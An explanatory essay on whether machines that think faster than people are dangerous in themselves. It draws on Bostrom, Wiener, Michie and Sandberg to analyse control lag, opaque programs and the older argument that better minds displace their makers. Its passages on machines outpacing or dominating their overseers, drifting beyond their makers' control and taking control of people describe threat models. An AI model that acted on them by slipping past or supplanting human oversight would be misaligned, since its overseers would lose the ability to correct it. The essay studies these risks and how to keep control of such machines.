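# Whether machines that think faster than humans are dangerous in themselves

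## What it would mean for fast thinking to be dangerous in itself

One of the older questions about artificial intelligence is whether a machine that thinks faster than people endangers them by its speed alone. Some writers argue that people cannot control what they cannot keep up with. Others argue that harm comes from a machine's aims, its owners or the equipment it can operate, and that speed is no more dangerous in a thinking machine than in a pocket calculator. Writers had set out most of the positions by the 1980s, and later writers on superintelligence (intellects far beyond the best human minds) returned to them.

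In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, the copy could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend who thinks at ordinary speed dropped a teacup, the copy would have time to order a new one, read a couple of papers and take a nap before the cup landed. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces the passage.

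Now suppose that the copied person is an honest bookkeeper. Her goals and knowledge are the same as before, and she still acts through the same email account and bank log-in. Her employer then makes her think 10,000 times faster. Does that change make anyone less safe?

### Faster, better, more numerous

"Smarter than us" can mean several things. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, sets out the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people do work that other animals cannot. It need not be faster than a person, though *Quality superintelligence*,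 a reference entry by Pablo and Leo on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Bostrom's definition as requiring at least human speed. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had drawn a similar distinction in 1993, between "weak superhumanity" (a human-level mind run very fast) and "strong superhumanity" (a mind of a higher kind).

Thinking faster is easy to confuse with having more thinkers, because both get more work done per day. *Superintelligence 5* illustrates the difference with the task of looking up one fact. Someone running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. Adding people helps when a job can be split into parts, but those people then have to communicate, which takes time. This is why large organisations are often slower than their own members. Someone who steals chewing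 gum from a supermarket chain, for example, faces the reactions of one employee, guided by procedures the company worked out months earlier.

Bostrom also claims that any of the three forms could in time build the other two, though they differ in what they can do directly. If he is right, a machine that is only fast at first may later think better as well. The most discussed route is an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines that design better ones still. (A speed explosion is the special case where each round improves only the pace of thought, so that the next round takes less time.) In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), the computer scientist Yorick Wilks found Bostrom's claim odd, pointing out that faster processors had not by themselves made AI any better. He credited the progress to better theories and algorithms and to larger capacity. That is a fair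 point about chips, but Bostrom was talking about what a fast mind might invent with its extra time, and the record of fast chips with no such mind running on them is little evidence about that.

### Three readings and a test

"Dangerous in itself" has at least three meanings, and people who argue about it frequently have different ones in mind.

The strongest version of the claim is that a sufficiently fast machine is dangerous whatever its goals and however good its owners' intentions. Critch comes close to this view in *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, where he uses slowed-down film to argue that the speed gap alone poses a risk. A commenter replied that a ten-million-fold advantage in processing need not be a ten-million-fold advantage in capability, and asked for one concrete attack that speed makes possible and that people could not carry out.

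A more modest claim is that **speed adds danger** whatever the machine's aims. The usual mechanism is control lag, which is the time people need to notice, understand and correct what a machine is doing, relative to the time the machine takes to do it. A mistake that goes unnoticed for an hour does more damage if the machine does a year's work in that hour.

Speed may instead **only multiply** a danger that comes from elsewhere. An embezzler who works faster steals more per hour, but an honest bookkeeper working 10,000 times faster still steals nothing.

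Let *s* be the number of times faster a machine does a given piece of thinking than a person does, and let *D* be the danger the same machine would pose at human speed. If speed adds danger, the total danger is *D* + *g*(*s*), where *g* grows with *s*. If speed multiplies danger, the total is *m*(*s*) × *D*, where *m* grows with *s*, and a machine with *D* = 0 is harmless at any speed. If speed alone is enough to make a machine dangerous, there is some value of *s* beyond which the total is high for every *D*.

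How reassuring the multiplying version is depends on how often *D* is zero. Bostrom popularized two claims that bear on this. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final aim, so competence doesn't guarantee good intentions. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different aims give reasons for the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Someone who accepts both will expect *D* to be above zero for most capable machines, and can be alarmed by speed while denying that it is dangerous in itself.

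We can tell the readings apart by raising only the machine's speed, with its aims, knowledge and means of action held fixed, and asking whether expected harm rises (each possible harm weighted by its probability). We do this for both the honest bookkeeper and the embezzler. If harm rises only for the embezzler, speed multiplies existing danger. If it rises for both, speed adds danger of its own. If the honest bookkeeper becomes catastrophic at some speed, speed alone is enough to cause catastrophe.

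Holding everything else fixed while varying speed is awkward, because speed also changes what a thinker knows and can do. A bookkeeper who has thought for a subjective year knows more than she did at the start, even if she has received no new facts, because thinking is partly working out what follows from what she already knows. She can also handle far more mail through her one email account. The sensible rule is to fix her starting position, meaning the facts she has and the accounts she can reach when her thinking speeds up. Anything she gains from there just by thinking faster counts as an effect of speed, but gains from a second copy of her or a better brain do not.

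The test also allows *g*(*s*) to be negative, as when a fast machine prevents a fast accident. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) gives the example of the airbag, whose control unit has to decide whether to inflate it within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. If that decision were slower, people would die.

*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* comes close to running the test on a person. It considers a room, borrowed from a cartoon, in which time passes faster than outside, and looks for uses that would change the world. It finds none, partly because going in has serious drawbacks for a human, and partly because much scientific work is not thinking. However, most of these drawbacks do not apply to an emulated mind, which the essay concludes could exploit a speed-up quite effectively. The answer for a sped-up human therefore may not hold for a machine.

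Wilks argues that speed cannot be sufficient for superintelligence, because very fast arithmetical calculators have existed for decades and nobody considers them intelligent. He is surely right, since a calculator running a million times faster would still only do arithmetic. Bostrom's definition avoids the objection only because it starts from something that can already do what a human mind does.

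But that objection is about intelligence, and a machine may not need intelligence to be dangerous. Wilks supplies an example, although he uses it for another purpose. IBM's Watson beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and he attributes its success largely to the buzzer, which it could always press first because it had no nerves between brain and arm. In his view, Watson understood nothing of the texts it searched. If he is right, this is a small case of speed beating better minds in a contest that rewards whoever is first.

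He also complains that Bostrom slips from describing a fast mind to describing a fast body. A superfast thinker leafing through a phone directory would still turn the pages at the speed of human hands. The teacup case partly supports him, since the watcher can observe the whole fall but could not catch the cup with ordinary arms. Faster thinking does not speed up hands, experiments, deliveries or other people's decisions, so these are bottlenecks.

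### What a speed-up factor amounts to

As Sandberg remarks, if everything sped up equally there would be no change. To speed something up is to fit more of it between other events, or to make it happen before something that it used to follow. A speed-up factor therefore needs an outside clock to mean anything, and the conversion is plain multiplication:

| Speed-up factor | One outside second | One outside hour | One outside week |
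|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 seconds | 30 hours | 7 months |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.1 years | 190 years |
| 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 114 years | 19,000 years |

Bostrom's illustrations are mostly accurate. He says that an emulation running a million times faster than a human would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day, and eight hours times a million is about 913 years. He exaggerates a bit when he says that a mind running 10,000 times faster would see a teacup fall for "several hours". A one-metre fall takes about 0.45 seconds, which at that speed would seem like an hour and a quarter.

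The idea that a machine might think a million times faster than a human usually comes from comparing hardware. In a passage reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second (200 Hz), with microprocessors, which run at about two billion cycles a second (2 GHz). The ratio is ten million. Bostrom's stated conclusion is that the brain has to work in parallel, because it is bad at any computation that needs many steps in sequence. He does not conclude there that a mind on a chip would think ten million times faster. At 200 firings a second, someone who recognises a face in half a second does so with a chain of at most about 100 firings, while billions of neurons are active in parallel.

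A clock tick and a neuron's firing also represent different amounts of work. One participant in the forum discussion *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* describes a neuron as combining about 1,000 inputs before it fires or stays silent, and a processor may need a great many ticks to do the same. Language models allow a rough check. They write in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. A model producing 100 tokens a second spends 10 milliseconds on each, during which a 2 GHz clock ticks 20 million times. A person talking at 160 words a minute takes about 280 milliseconds to say the same amount, enough time for a neuron to fire 56 times. The clock therefore ticks about ten million times as fast as the neuron fires, but the model produces words only about 28 times as fast as the person.

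Some writers accept the objection and lower their estimates of machine speed to account for it. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows a thousand transistor operations for each neural spike and still arrives at thought 10,000 times faster than a human's. A commenter in *Good depictions of speed mismatches between advanced AI* supposes that engineers are 100,000 times worse than the brain at running its algorithms in parallel, which still leaves machines 100 times faster. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody knows how large the reduction should be, and both figures are illustrations. The supplement says that its thousand operations are not a prediction of what a full simulation of a neuron would take.

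### How fast people and models are

The most quoted figure for the speed of human thought is 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, derive it from tasks such as typing. An advanced typist produces two words, or ten characters, a second, and each character carries only about one bit of information because English is so predictable. Other activities give similar rates: about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits, 12 for inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded, and 28 to 45 for reading.

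The bits-per-second figure for human thought measures behaviour. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, it counts how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove per second, and leaves out mental activity that doesn't affect that outcome. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's objection that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which on their account carries most of a person's information. Even for speech, estimates range from 39 bits a second across 17 languages to 13 for conversational English in *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024), which takes into account how much a listener can guess from context. For deliberate, step-by-step thought, one can claim little more than that the rate is somewhere in the tens of bits a second.

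Speeds are easier to compare in words. Zheng and Meister give 160 words a minute as the recommended pace for a spoken presentation, and their reading figures come to roughly 340 to 540 words a minute at five characters a word. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured these rates for models on its *LLM Leaderboard* in early November 2026. The last two columns convert its timings for a reply of about 500 tokens.

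| Model (effort setting) | Tokens a second | Words a minute while writing | Multiple of speech | Seconds from question to end of reply | Words a minute, wait included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 89 | 4,000 | 25 | 158 | 143 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 94 | 4,200 | 26 | 633 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 67 | 3,000 | 19 | 356 | 63 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 71,000 | 440 | 0.9 | 25,000 |

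A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 4,500 words a minute, about 30 times as fast as people speak and 8 to 13 times as fast as they read. Someone who wanted to read all its output as it appeared would need about ten others to help.

In the last column, which counts from the question, the three leading models deliver words more slowly than a lecturer. Their output speeds are far higher because Artificial Analysis' *LLM Performance Leaderboard* starts timing output only once text begins to arrive, and these models reason at length first. Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting takes 627 seconds to begin. If it writes at the same 94 tokens a second throughout, it produces some 44,000 words of reasoning before a 375-word reply. A person would also need time to think about the question, quite possibly more than ten minutes, so 36 words a minute is no better a measure of thinking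 speed than 4,200. A proper speed-up factor would compare how long the model and the person take to finish the same work to the same standard, and it would differ from one piece of work to the next.

The rates also don't measure quality. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL writes 428 tokens a second and scores 14 on the firm's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, while Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60. Speed and quality can trade off even within a single model. On its lowest setting, Claude Opus 5.5 starts its reply after 11 seconds and scores 35, while the ten-minute version scores 59. A rate for one conversation also leaves out how many conversations the same model is holding at once, which falls under Bostrom's collective form, not speed.

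Changes in speed alone do happen, but so far they have been small. About the closest example on the market is a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic began selling in February 2026, which runs 2.5 times as fast as the standard version at six times the price (Willison, 2026).

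## The view that people react too slowly to control fast machines

The classic argument that speed adds danger of its own comes from the mathematician Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He argued against the belief that machines produce only what people put into them, and that their makers can therefore always step in and change what they do.

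### Criticism that comes too late

Wiener accepted that people can probably understand any machine they build, sooner or later. He worried that understanding it might take longer than the machine takes to do its job, and he allowed that the delay might run to years or generations. Machines already worked far faster than people at a limited range of tasks, so they could outdo people at those tasks without being more intelligent. A machine may therefore finish a job long before anyone understands how it did it, and although people can still criticise what it did, they may be too late to prevent it.

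His simplest example is a car. Even if the brakes work and nobody wants a crash, the car may hit a wall before the driver has noticed the danger and reacted.

A working switch helps only if someone knows when to use it. Wiener compared the owner of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who can't stand up because no signals come back from the muscles and tendons about the body's position. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and has almost drowned when his master returns. Wiener added that a library containing the right counter-spell might not have saved him, since he could have drowned while looking it up.

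His most down-to-earth example is a bottle factory. Its owner programs it for maximum productivity and is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory does exactly what he told it to do, and it isn't clever, hostile or even a fast thinker. The damage depends on how many bottles it makes before he finds out, which is its rate of output multiplied by his delay.

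A learning machine is harder to control because it changes while people are still studying it. Wiener's example was a checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM. The program scored each legal move by features such as the pieces it would win, and from time to time it reviewed its past games and adjusted the weight of each feature to fit what had led to wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat Samuel. Wiener concluded that it had escaped its maker's fully effective control, but Samuel disputed this in a reply the same year. Losing to a program at checkers is not the same as losing control of it. But besides reacting late, as a driver does, the programmer has outdated knowledge of his program, whereas the driver knows how the car behaves.

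Wiener was writing during the nuclear arms race. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong 2004) recounts that a president who sent out bombers had two or three hours to call them back. With missiles, he had to decide within a few minutes and could not recall them after launch. Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would be used to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the scoring of the game didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might achieve a winning score while destroying the country. Wiener advised people to be sure they have given a machine the purpose they really want when its action is too "fast and irrevocable" for anyone to intervene.

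Four years later he put more of the blame on people. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said that the danger was essentially intellectual laziness, the willingness to leave decisions to a machine out of worship for gadgets. He said that if this led to disaster, it would be suicide, not assassination. He objected to systems that would tell commanders when to fire, and wanted systems that would show them what would happen if they fired in many different circumstances, and when they should not. The two positions are compatible, because people usually have plenty of time to decide whether to start a fast machine, even though they may have no time to correct it once it is running.

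### How delay defeats correction

A short equation shows how a delay can defeat someone who is correcting in the right direction all along. Let *x*(*t*) be the error at time *t*, meaning how far a process is from where its owner wants it. The owner sees the error only after a delay *d*, and corrects it in proportion to what she sees, with strength *k*:

*x*′(*t*) = −*k* *x*(*t* − *d*)

Without the delay, the error would shrink smoothly for any positive *k*. Because of the delay, the owner keeps correcting an error that may have already disappeared, and overshoots. At the tipping point, the error swings without growing or dying away, as *x* = cos(*ωt*) does. Its rate of change is −*ω* sin(*ωt*), and the equation requires this to equal −*k* cos(*ωt* − *ωd*). The two first match when *ωd* = π/2 and *ω* = *k*, so *kd* = π/2, or about 1.57. Every correction then comes a quarter of a cycle late.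 The swings die out if *kd* is lower and grow if it is higher.

Now take a bottle factory with 1,000 bottles too many. Stock reports reach the owner a month late, and she adjusts output so as to remove bottles at a monthly rate of half the reported surplus. Here *k* is 0.5 per month and *d* is one month, so *kd* is 0.5. Suppose the factory then runs ten times faster, so that the same adjustment has ten times the effect in a month, while the reports still take a month. Now *kd* is 5. If the surplus had stood at 1,000 for at least a month before she began, it develops as follows (a minus sign means too few bottles):

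| Months since she began | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed (*kd* = 0.5) | 1,000 | 500 | 125 | −21 | −39 |
| Ten times faster (*kd* = 5) | 1,000 | −4,000 | 3,500 | 15,167 | −47,125 |

In the faster factory the owner follows the same rule as before, and after four months she is 47,000 bottles short.

If she makes each adjustment a tenth as large, *kd* falls back to 0.5 and the results again match the top row of the table. Speed therefore doesn't have to make her lose control, as long as nothing else changes the surplus while she removes it.

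Unfortunately, some errors grow if left alone, as when a computer worm spreads from machine to machine. Suppose an uncorrected error grows at a rate *a*:

*x*′(*t*) = *a* *x*(*t*) − *k* *x*(*t* − *d*)

The strength of the owner's corrections, *k*, must be larger than the error's growth rate, *a*, or the error will outgrow them. But *k* must also be small enough that the delay, *d*, doesn't cause growing swings. Once *a* × *d* reaches 1, no value of *k* meets both conditions. If the error doubles every ten hours and the delay is five hours, *a* × *d* is about 0.35, and she can control the error. If the process runs ten times faster with the same delay, the error doubles every hour and *a* × *d* is about 3.5. The error is then 32 times as large by the time she first reacts, and correcting more gently won't help.

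An operator who reacts after a delay can still do better by predicting what the machine will do during that delay and correcting for where it will be. Drivers do this when they brake before a bend. But prediction requires some understanding of the machine, and several writers after Wiener thought people were losing that understanding.

### Machines that people cannot follow

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA, devoted a chapter of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) to the difficulty of understanding computer programs. In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, Rosenberg and Weizenbaum argue that how incomprehensible a system is and how much people have to trust it are strongly related. This adds a problem that the example of the car and the wall leaves out. With more time the driver can stop, but extra time is of little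 use to people who don't understand a system well enough to recognise the danger.

One reviewer of Weizenbaum's book, whose review Fujita (2023) reproduces, agreed that this was a great shortcoming but thought the danger came mainly from poor managers, since a competent manager understands the basis of a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them. The reviewer added that a program is less dangerous, whoever uses it, if it can show its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. This advice is sensible for a manager who has time to question the program, but it doesn't help much if the decision has already taken effect.

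The British AI researcher Donald Michie worked on the same problem, and in 1983 he and the chess master Danny Kopec wrote a report on the mismatch between machine representations and human concepts. *The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984) illustrates the mismatch with a chess program by Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories. The program played the ending of king and queen against king and rook, which the side with the queen can nearly always win. Thompson had the machine work backwards through all four million positions and store the best move for each in a table. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, took the queen's side against it and repeatedly failed to win, although every position they faced was a winning one. Chess players learn never to separate the king and rook in this ending, but the program often did. The masters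 asked what its strategy was, but it had none beyond looking up each move in the table.

Michie and Johnston then imagine a table of the same kind running a factory, a transport network or part of a country's defences. Two supervisors are there to step in if it malfunctions. One day it does the equivalent of separating its king and rook. The supervisors can see what it is doing and can stop it, but they can't tell whether it is malfunctioning or has found something brilliant. This is close to Wiener's ataxia, except that the signals arrive and nobody can interpret them.

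The opposite kind of program, which searches ahead through the possible moves, can fully account for its choice by printing every step. Michie and Johnston point out that the printout might contain a million positions, or a hundred million, and that no human could digest it. They estimate that a person doing intellectual work makes 18 mental discriminations a second. At one discrimination per position, a supervisor would need roughly 15 hours without a break to go through a million positions and 64 days for a hundred million. Such a printout is incomprehensible largely because it takes too long to read, so the problem is again control lag.

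They used the term "human window" for the range between programs that reveal too little and programs that reveal too much, where a machine uses amounts of memory and processing that a person could match. They expected the first serious danger to come from an "ultra-clever machine" rather than an ultra-intelligent one. An ultra-clever machine, in their sense, is one tuned under commercial pressure to do its job in whatever way suits the hardware best, however opaque the result. Like Wiener, they worried that a machine could be dangerous without being smarter than people.

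Michie and Johnston's remedy was to design programs from the start around concepts that their users already have. They thought that putting a friendly screen on an alien method would achieve as little as handing out telescopes in Dover to people who want to see the Eiffel Tower. They preferred expert systems, which reason by explicit rules. The medical system Mycin, for example, could answer a doctor who asked how it had reached its conclusion. An expert's knowledge is hard to extract completely, so Michie's *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* describes methods by which a computer derives the rules from examples of the expert's decisions. Michie and Johnston accepted that such programs would perform less well, and thought this worthwhile because machines, unlike people, keep getting cheaper. They would have let programs for routine jobs such as scheduling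 remain opaque, and insisted on the human window only for tasks that were too hard for a machine alone or that put lives or the economy at stake.

One detail of their plan shows its limits. They wanted factory robots to signal to each other in synthesised speech so that human supervisors could listen for trouble. This would work, but largely because the robots would have to talk at a human pace, and the faster they could otherwise communicate, the more speed they would lose. Putting everything in words doesn't solve the problem by itself either. The slowest setting of Claude Opus 5.5 in the previous section writes some 44,000 words of reasoning in about ten minutes. Even at the brisk reading speed given there, 340 to 540 words a minute, a person would need 80 to 130 minutes to read that, and most people would take longer. A supervisor who reads everything before the machine acts stays in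 control but gives up most of the speed. If the supervisor lets the machine act first, they may react too late to prevent harm, like Wiener's driver.

### Whose speed is the problem

Sandberg separates two problems that Wiener does not distinguish. A "cybernetic gap" is a difference in speed between computation and whoever has to control it, as when a supervisor can't brake in time. An "ethical gap" is a difference in speed between computation and the human world, which makes it hard to set the goals the machine should pursue. For example, a legislature might need three years to decide what a system should do, while the system changes every month.

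He also observes that control tends to appear and fail rather suddenly. Someone with slow reactions steers a boat too far one way and then too far the other, and a controller that becomes fast enough can abruptly make such a system stable. Conversely, a system that can no longer keep track of what it is regulating may become "worse than useless". This follows from the equation above, in which correcting eventually helps if *kd* is below 1.57 but makes the error larger with every round if *kd* is above it.

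Sandberg says that nothing changes if the controller and the process both speed up. In the equation, a process that runs ten times faster multiplies *k* by ten and a controller that reacts ten times faster divides *d* by ten, so *kd* stays the same. Wiener had made the related point that similar problems arise whichever side is faster. His example was the individual scientist, who has to judge whether science is serving human ends even though fifty years are like a day in the development of science.

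The argument therefore attributes the danger to the machine's speed relative to people's, not to the machine alone. It also applies to machines that don't think, such as missiles. Sandberg estimates that a missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington and five between Islamabad and Delhi, which leaves very little time to talk if someone launches one by accident.

Even if fast machines are not dangerous in isolation, people can still have reason to worry about them, as they can with weapons.

 
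People's reaction times are more or less fixed, so whenever the correcting is left to people, a faster machine means a wider gap.

The honest bookkeeper from the previous section would not steal from her employer, but she could misread an instruction and pay every supplier twice. At ordinary speed, he spots the mistake the next morning, when it has cost him a few payments. At 10,000 times that speed, she does the equivalent of 20,000 eight-hour days of work in the sixteen hours between closing time and morning, if the bank can process the payments that fast. In this example, speed makes an honest worker more dangerous, so it does more than multiply bad intentions.

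However, this can happen only if she or her instructions are flawed, the payments are hard to reverse, and she is free to pay before anyone has checked. Without any one of these conditions, most of the extra danger disappears. Wiener's argument therefore doesn't support the strongest reading, that enough speed makes any machine dangerous.

The employer can control the third condition directly by requiring a signature for each payment. The bookkeeper is then no faster in practice than the person who signs, so the employer loses the benefit of the bookkeeper's speed. Sandberg notes that the slowest participant sets the pace of an interaction, which gives fast systems a reason to deal mostly with each other. He describes a similar problem for drone pilots, who limit performance as the systems around them get faster. They are blamed for this and for morally questionable actions, even though exercising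 moral responsibility takes time.

### Handing control to another machine

The obvious reply is that a fast machine can make the corrections instead of a person. Michie and Johnston describe a planned robot vehicle for Mars, whose television pictures would take between four and twenty minutes to reach Earth. Commands would take just as long to get back, so if a chasm appeared in front of the vehicle, an order to stop would arrive long after it had fallen in. The engineers' solution was to make the vehicle intelligent enough to look after itself and to send it only broad instructions. Sandberg reports that seismic detectors in Japan stop trains before an earthquake's waves reach them, which no human could react quickly enough to do.

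These are good answers to the claim that people must lose control of anything faster than themselves. Sandberg responds that automation creates a problem of delegation. His example is the circuit breaker, an automatic rule that halts trading on a financial market. It stops the kinds of event its designers described in advance but may let anything else through, which can give people a false sense of security. A trigger that is too broad produces false alarms, and one that is too narrow misses real trouble. For example, a breaker that watches trading volume and value may miss a change in how prices move together that warns of a wider failure. Fast controllers also add more fast parts to the system, and Sandberg lists a separate cause of lost control in which every part works well but the system as a whole goes wrong.

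An automatic controller can close the cybernetic gap but not the ethical one, because people still have to decide beforehand, at their own speed, what counts as trouble. Wiener reached the same conclusion by another route when he said that a machine nobody can interrupt had better have the right purpose. Speed doesn't give a machine a wrong purpose, but it can keep people from noticing one in time.

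This problem is more serious when the danger is harder to describe. Stopping a train in an earthquake requires a detector that recognises shaking ground, and engineers can test it for years before they rely on it. A controller for the fast bookkeeper would have to recognise mistakes that nobody had listed and distinguish them from proper payments. It would need much of her competence as well as her speed, so her employer would have to supervise it too.

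As one alternative, Sandberg mentions limiting the machine's speed by law, for instance with compulsory delays on stock markets. Another is to arrange control in layers, as many human institutions do. Constitutions change slowly, and beneath them laws, policies and fashions change at increasing speed. In such a system, each layer has to keep up only with the one below it, so people can supervise something much faster than themselves without following its every step. This fails if one layer can no longer supervise the one below it. Sandberg suggests that this may have contributed to the financial crisis, because regulators did not understand the changing financial instruments they were supposed to oversee.

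## The view that better minds displace their makers

Extra time to react does little to help a supervisor whose machine thinks better than the supervisor does. Writers worried about such machines long before electronic computers existed. Their basic argument is that people rule other animals because they think better, so anything that thinks better than people will come to rule people.

Put like that, the argument is about the quality of thought, not its speed. But the people who made it had several different advantages in mind, and some of them didn't think displacement would be bad.

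### Butler and the pace of improvement

In June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, later a well-known English novelist. The letter applied the theory of evolution to machinery less than four years after Darwin had published it. Butler wrote that machines had advanced with "gigantic strides" from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship in the world, while animals and plants had developed slowly. He argued that usefulness to people determined which machines survived, as natural selection does for animals. The pocket watch, for instance, had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction.

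Butler concluded that people were creating their own successors. They were giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves every day, and he thought this ability would do for machines what intellect had done for people. He expected that people would find themselves the inferior race "in the course of ages".

Butler was alarmed by how fast machines improved from one generation to the next. An engineer can change a design by next year, while an animal species may need thousands of generations for a comparable change. His conclusion could hold even for machines that thought more slowly than people, as long as they kept improving and people did not.

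It is unclear whether Samuel Butler thought displacement was a harm. In his 1863 letter "Darwin among the Machines", he expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and to be "probably better off" than in their present wild state. Machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. Yet he ended the letter by calling for immediate war to the death against every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, they were slaves already. He was plainly joking some of the time, as when he claimed that eating meat had added far more to the happiness of animals than it had taken away.

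The comforting part of Butler's letter depends on machines needing people, and he saw how that need could end. He noted that machines already helped to make other machines and that people had every interest in taking this further. His example of the horse weakens the reassurance. People in Victorian England kept many horses because they needed them, and they kept far fewer once engines did the work, which could happen without anyone disliking horses. A century after Butler, the critic Lewis Mumford saw something similar in large organisations. As Hong recounts, Mumford thought that automation had removed the worst weakness of authoritarian systems, which was their dependence on people who resisted and sometimes disobeyed.

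Butler expanded the letter in 1865, as he recalls in the preface to his novel *Erewhon* (1872). The novel describes a country that destroyed most of its machines after a scholar convinced its inhabitants that machines would supplant people. Another scholar in the book disagrees and argues that machines are extra limbs. If he is right, better machines make people better equipped.

### Turing and the feeble powers of people

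The mathematician Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, brought this worry from fiction into a radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951). He asked what would become of people if a machine came to think more intelligently than they do. Even if they could keep it subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would feel "greatly humbled" as a species. He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede people. Hardly anyone denies that this could happen, but people don't worry about it because they have lived with pigs and rats for so long without the animals becoming much cleverer. Turing thought the danger from machines was much closer and that, if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

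In the same talk, Turing said that a computer needs enough speed, enough storage and the right program to imitate a brain. He thought that the computers of 1951 might well be fast enough already, but that they had too little storage. He guessed that the job required a machine at least a hundred times as large as the computer at Manchester, and nobody knew how to write the program. If he was right, computers already had the speed to imitate a brain, and that speed had not made them dangerous.

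In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC discussion programme, Turing said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Gonçalves, *Irony with a Point*, 2023). The statistician I. J. Good later gave a reason for this, that a clever enough machine could design cleverer ones. Turing said that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. A machine that thought slowly could have both of these advantages. They resemble what culture does for people, who learn from each other and hand on what they know before they die.

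Turing spoke of danger and anxiety about this prospect, but the only injury he described in the first talk was to human pride. Gonçalves reads both talks as satire with a serious, hopeful purpose, directed at intellectuals who were protecting their own power. Part of his evidence is a 1947 lecture in which Turing divided the people around a planned computer into "masters", who would write its programs, and "servants", who would feed it punched cards. Turing expected the machine to take over both jobs, and he saw a "very real danger" that the masters would resist by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish". On Gonçalves's reading, Turing hoped that intelligent machines would spread power more widely, since he pictured individuals owning and educating them, much as parents bring up children.

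This explains the jokes and why Turing aimed so many of them at intellectuals, but it doesn't show that he thought people would be safe. A machine that takes power from a few officials might keep it, and the passages Gonçalves quotes contain no argument that the machine would pass it on to everyone else.

### Wiener's clever slave

Turing's suggestion to turn off the power assumes that the people at the switch would still make the decisions. Wiener had a reason to doubt this, separate from his argument about reaction times. He thought slavery was self-contradictory as well as cruel, because owners want a slave who is intelligent enough to help them but obeys completely, and complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. He supposed that a clever Greek philosopher who belonged to a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions.

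Suppose the Greek recommends selling a farm, for reasons the Roman can't follow. The Roman can accept the advice, and then the slave has in effect made the decision, or refuse it and lose the benefit of owning a clever slave. He will accept the advice more and more often if it usually turns out well. The slave can take a week over each answer and still end up running the estate, so the danger here comes from the quality of his thinking rather than its speed. He doesn't need to want power, at least at first.

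Unlike Butler and Turing, Wiener was clear about the harm. He wrote that as machines operated at ever higher psychological levels, the "catastrophe" that Butler foresaw was coming nearer. He explained that people in Butler's day had less to fear because their machines had power but could not think or communicate.

Wiener's example of the Greek philosopher slave supports only part of this view. He named no actual case, and even a slave who dominated his master's decisions remained a slave, because Roman law, soldiers and other slaveholders backed the owner. Intelligence could give the philosopher influence over one man, but it didn't by itself make Greeks the rulers of Rome. The word "complete" also limits the claim, since a slave could be very good at bookkeeping and perfectly obedient in doing it. The conflict becomes serious only when he understands his owner's affairs better than the owner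 does.

Wiener did not think that machines were close to this. He thought the brain's strength was its ability to change itself into a new machine, and owed little to accuracy or speed. Engineers had already built machines that followed a fixed policy, and had begun to build machines whose policy improved with experience. He saw no definite limit to how many further levels of this kind they could add. But he expected the brain to remain better at some level for a long time, even if that level kept rising.

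### Can people make something smarter than themselves?

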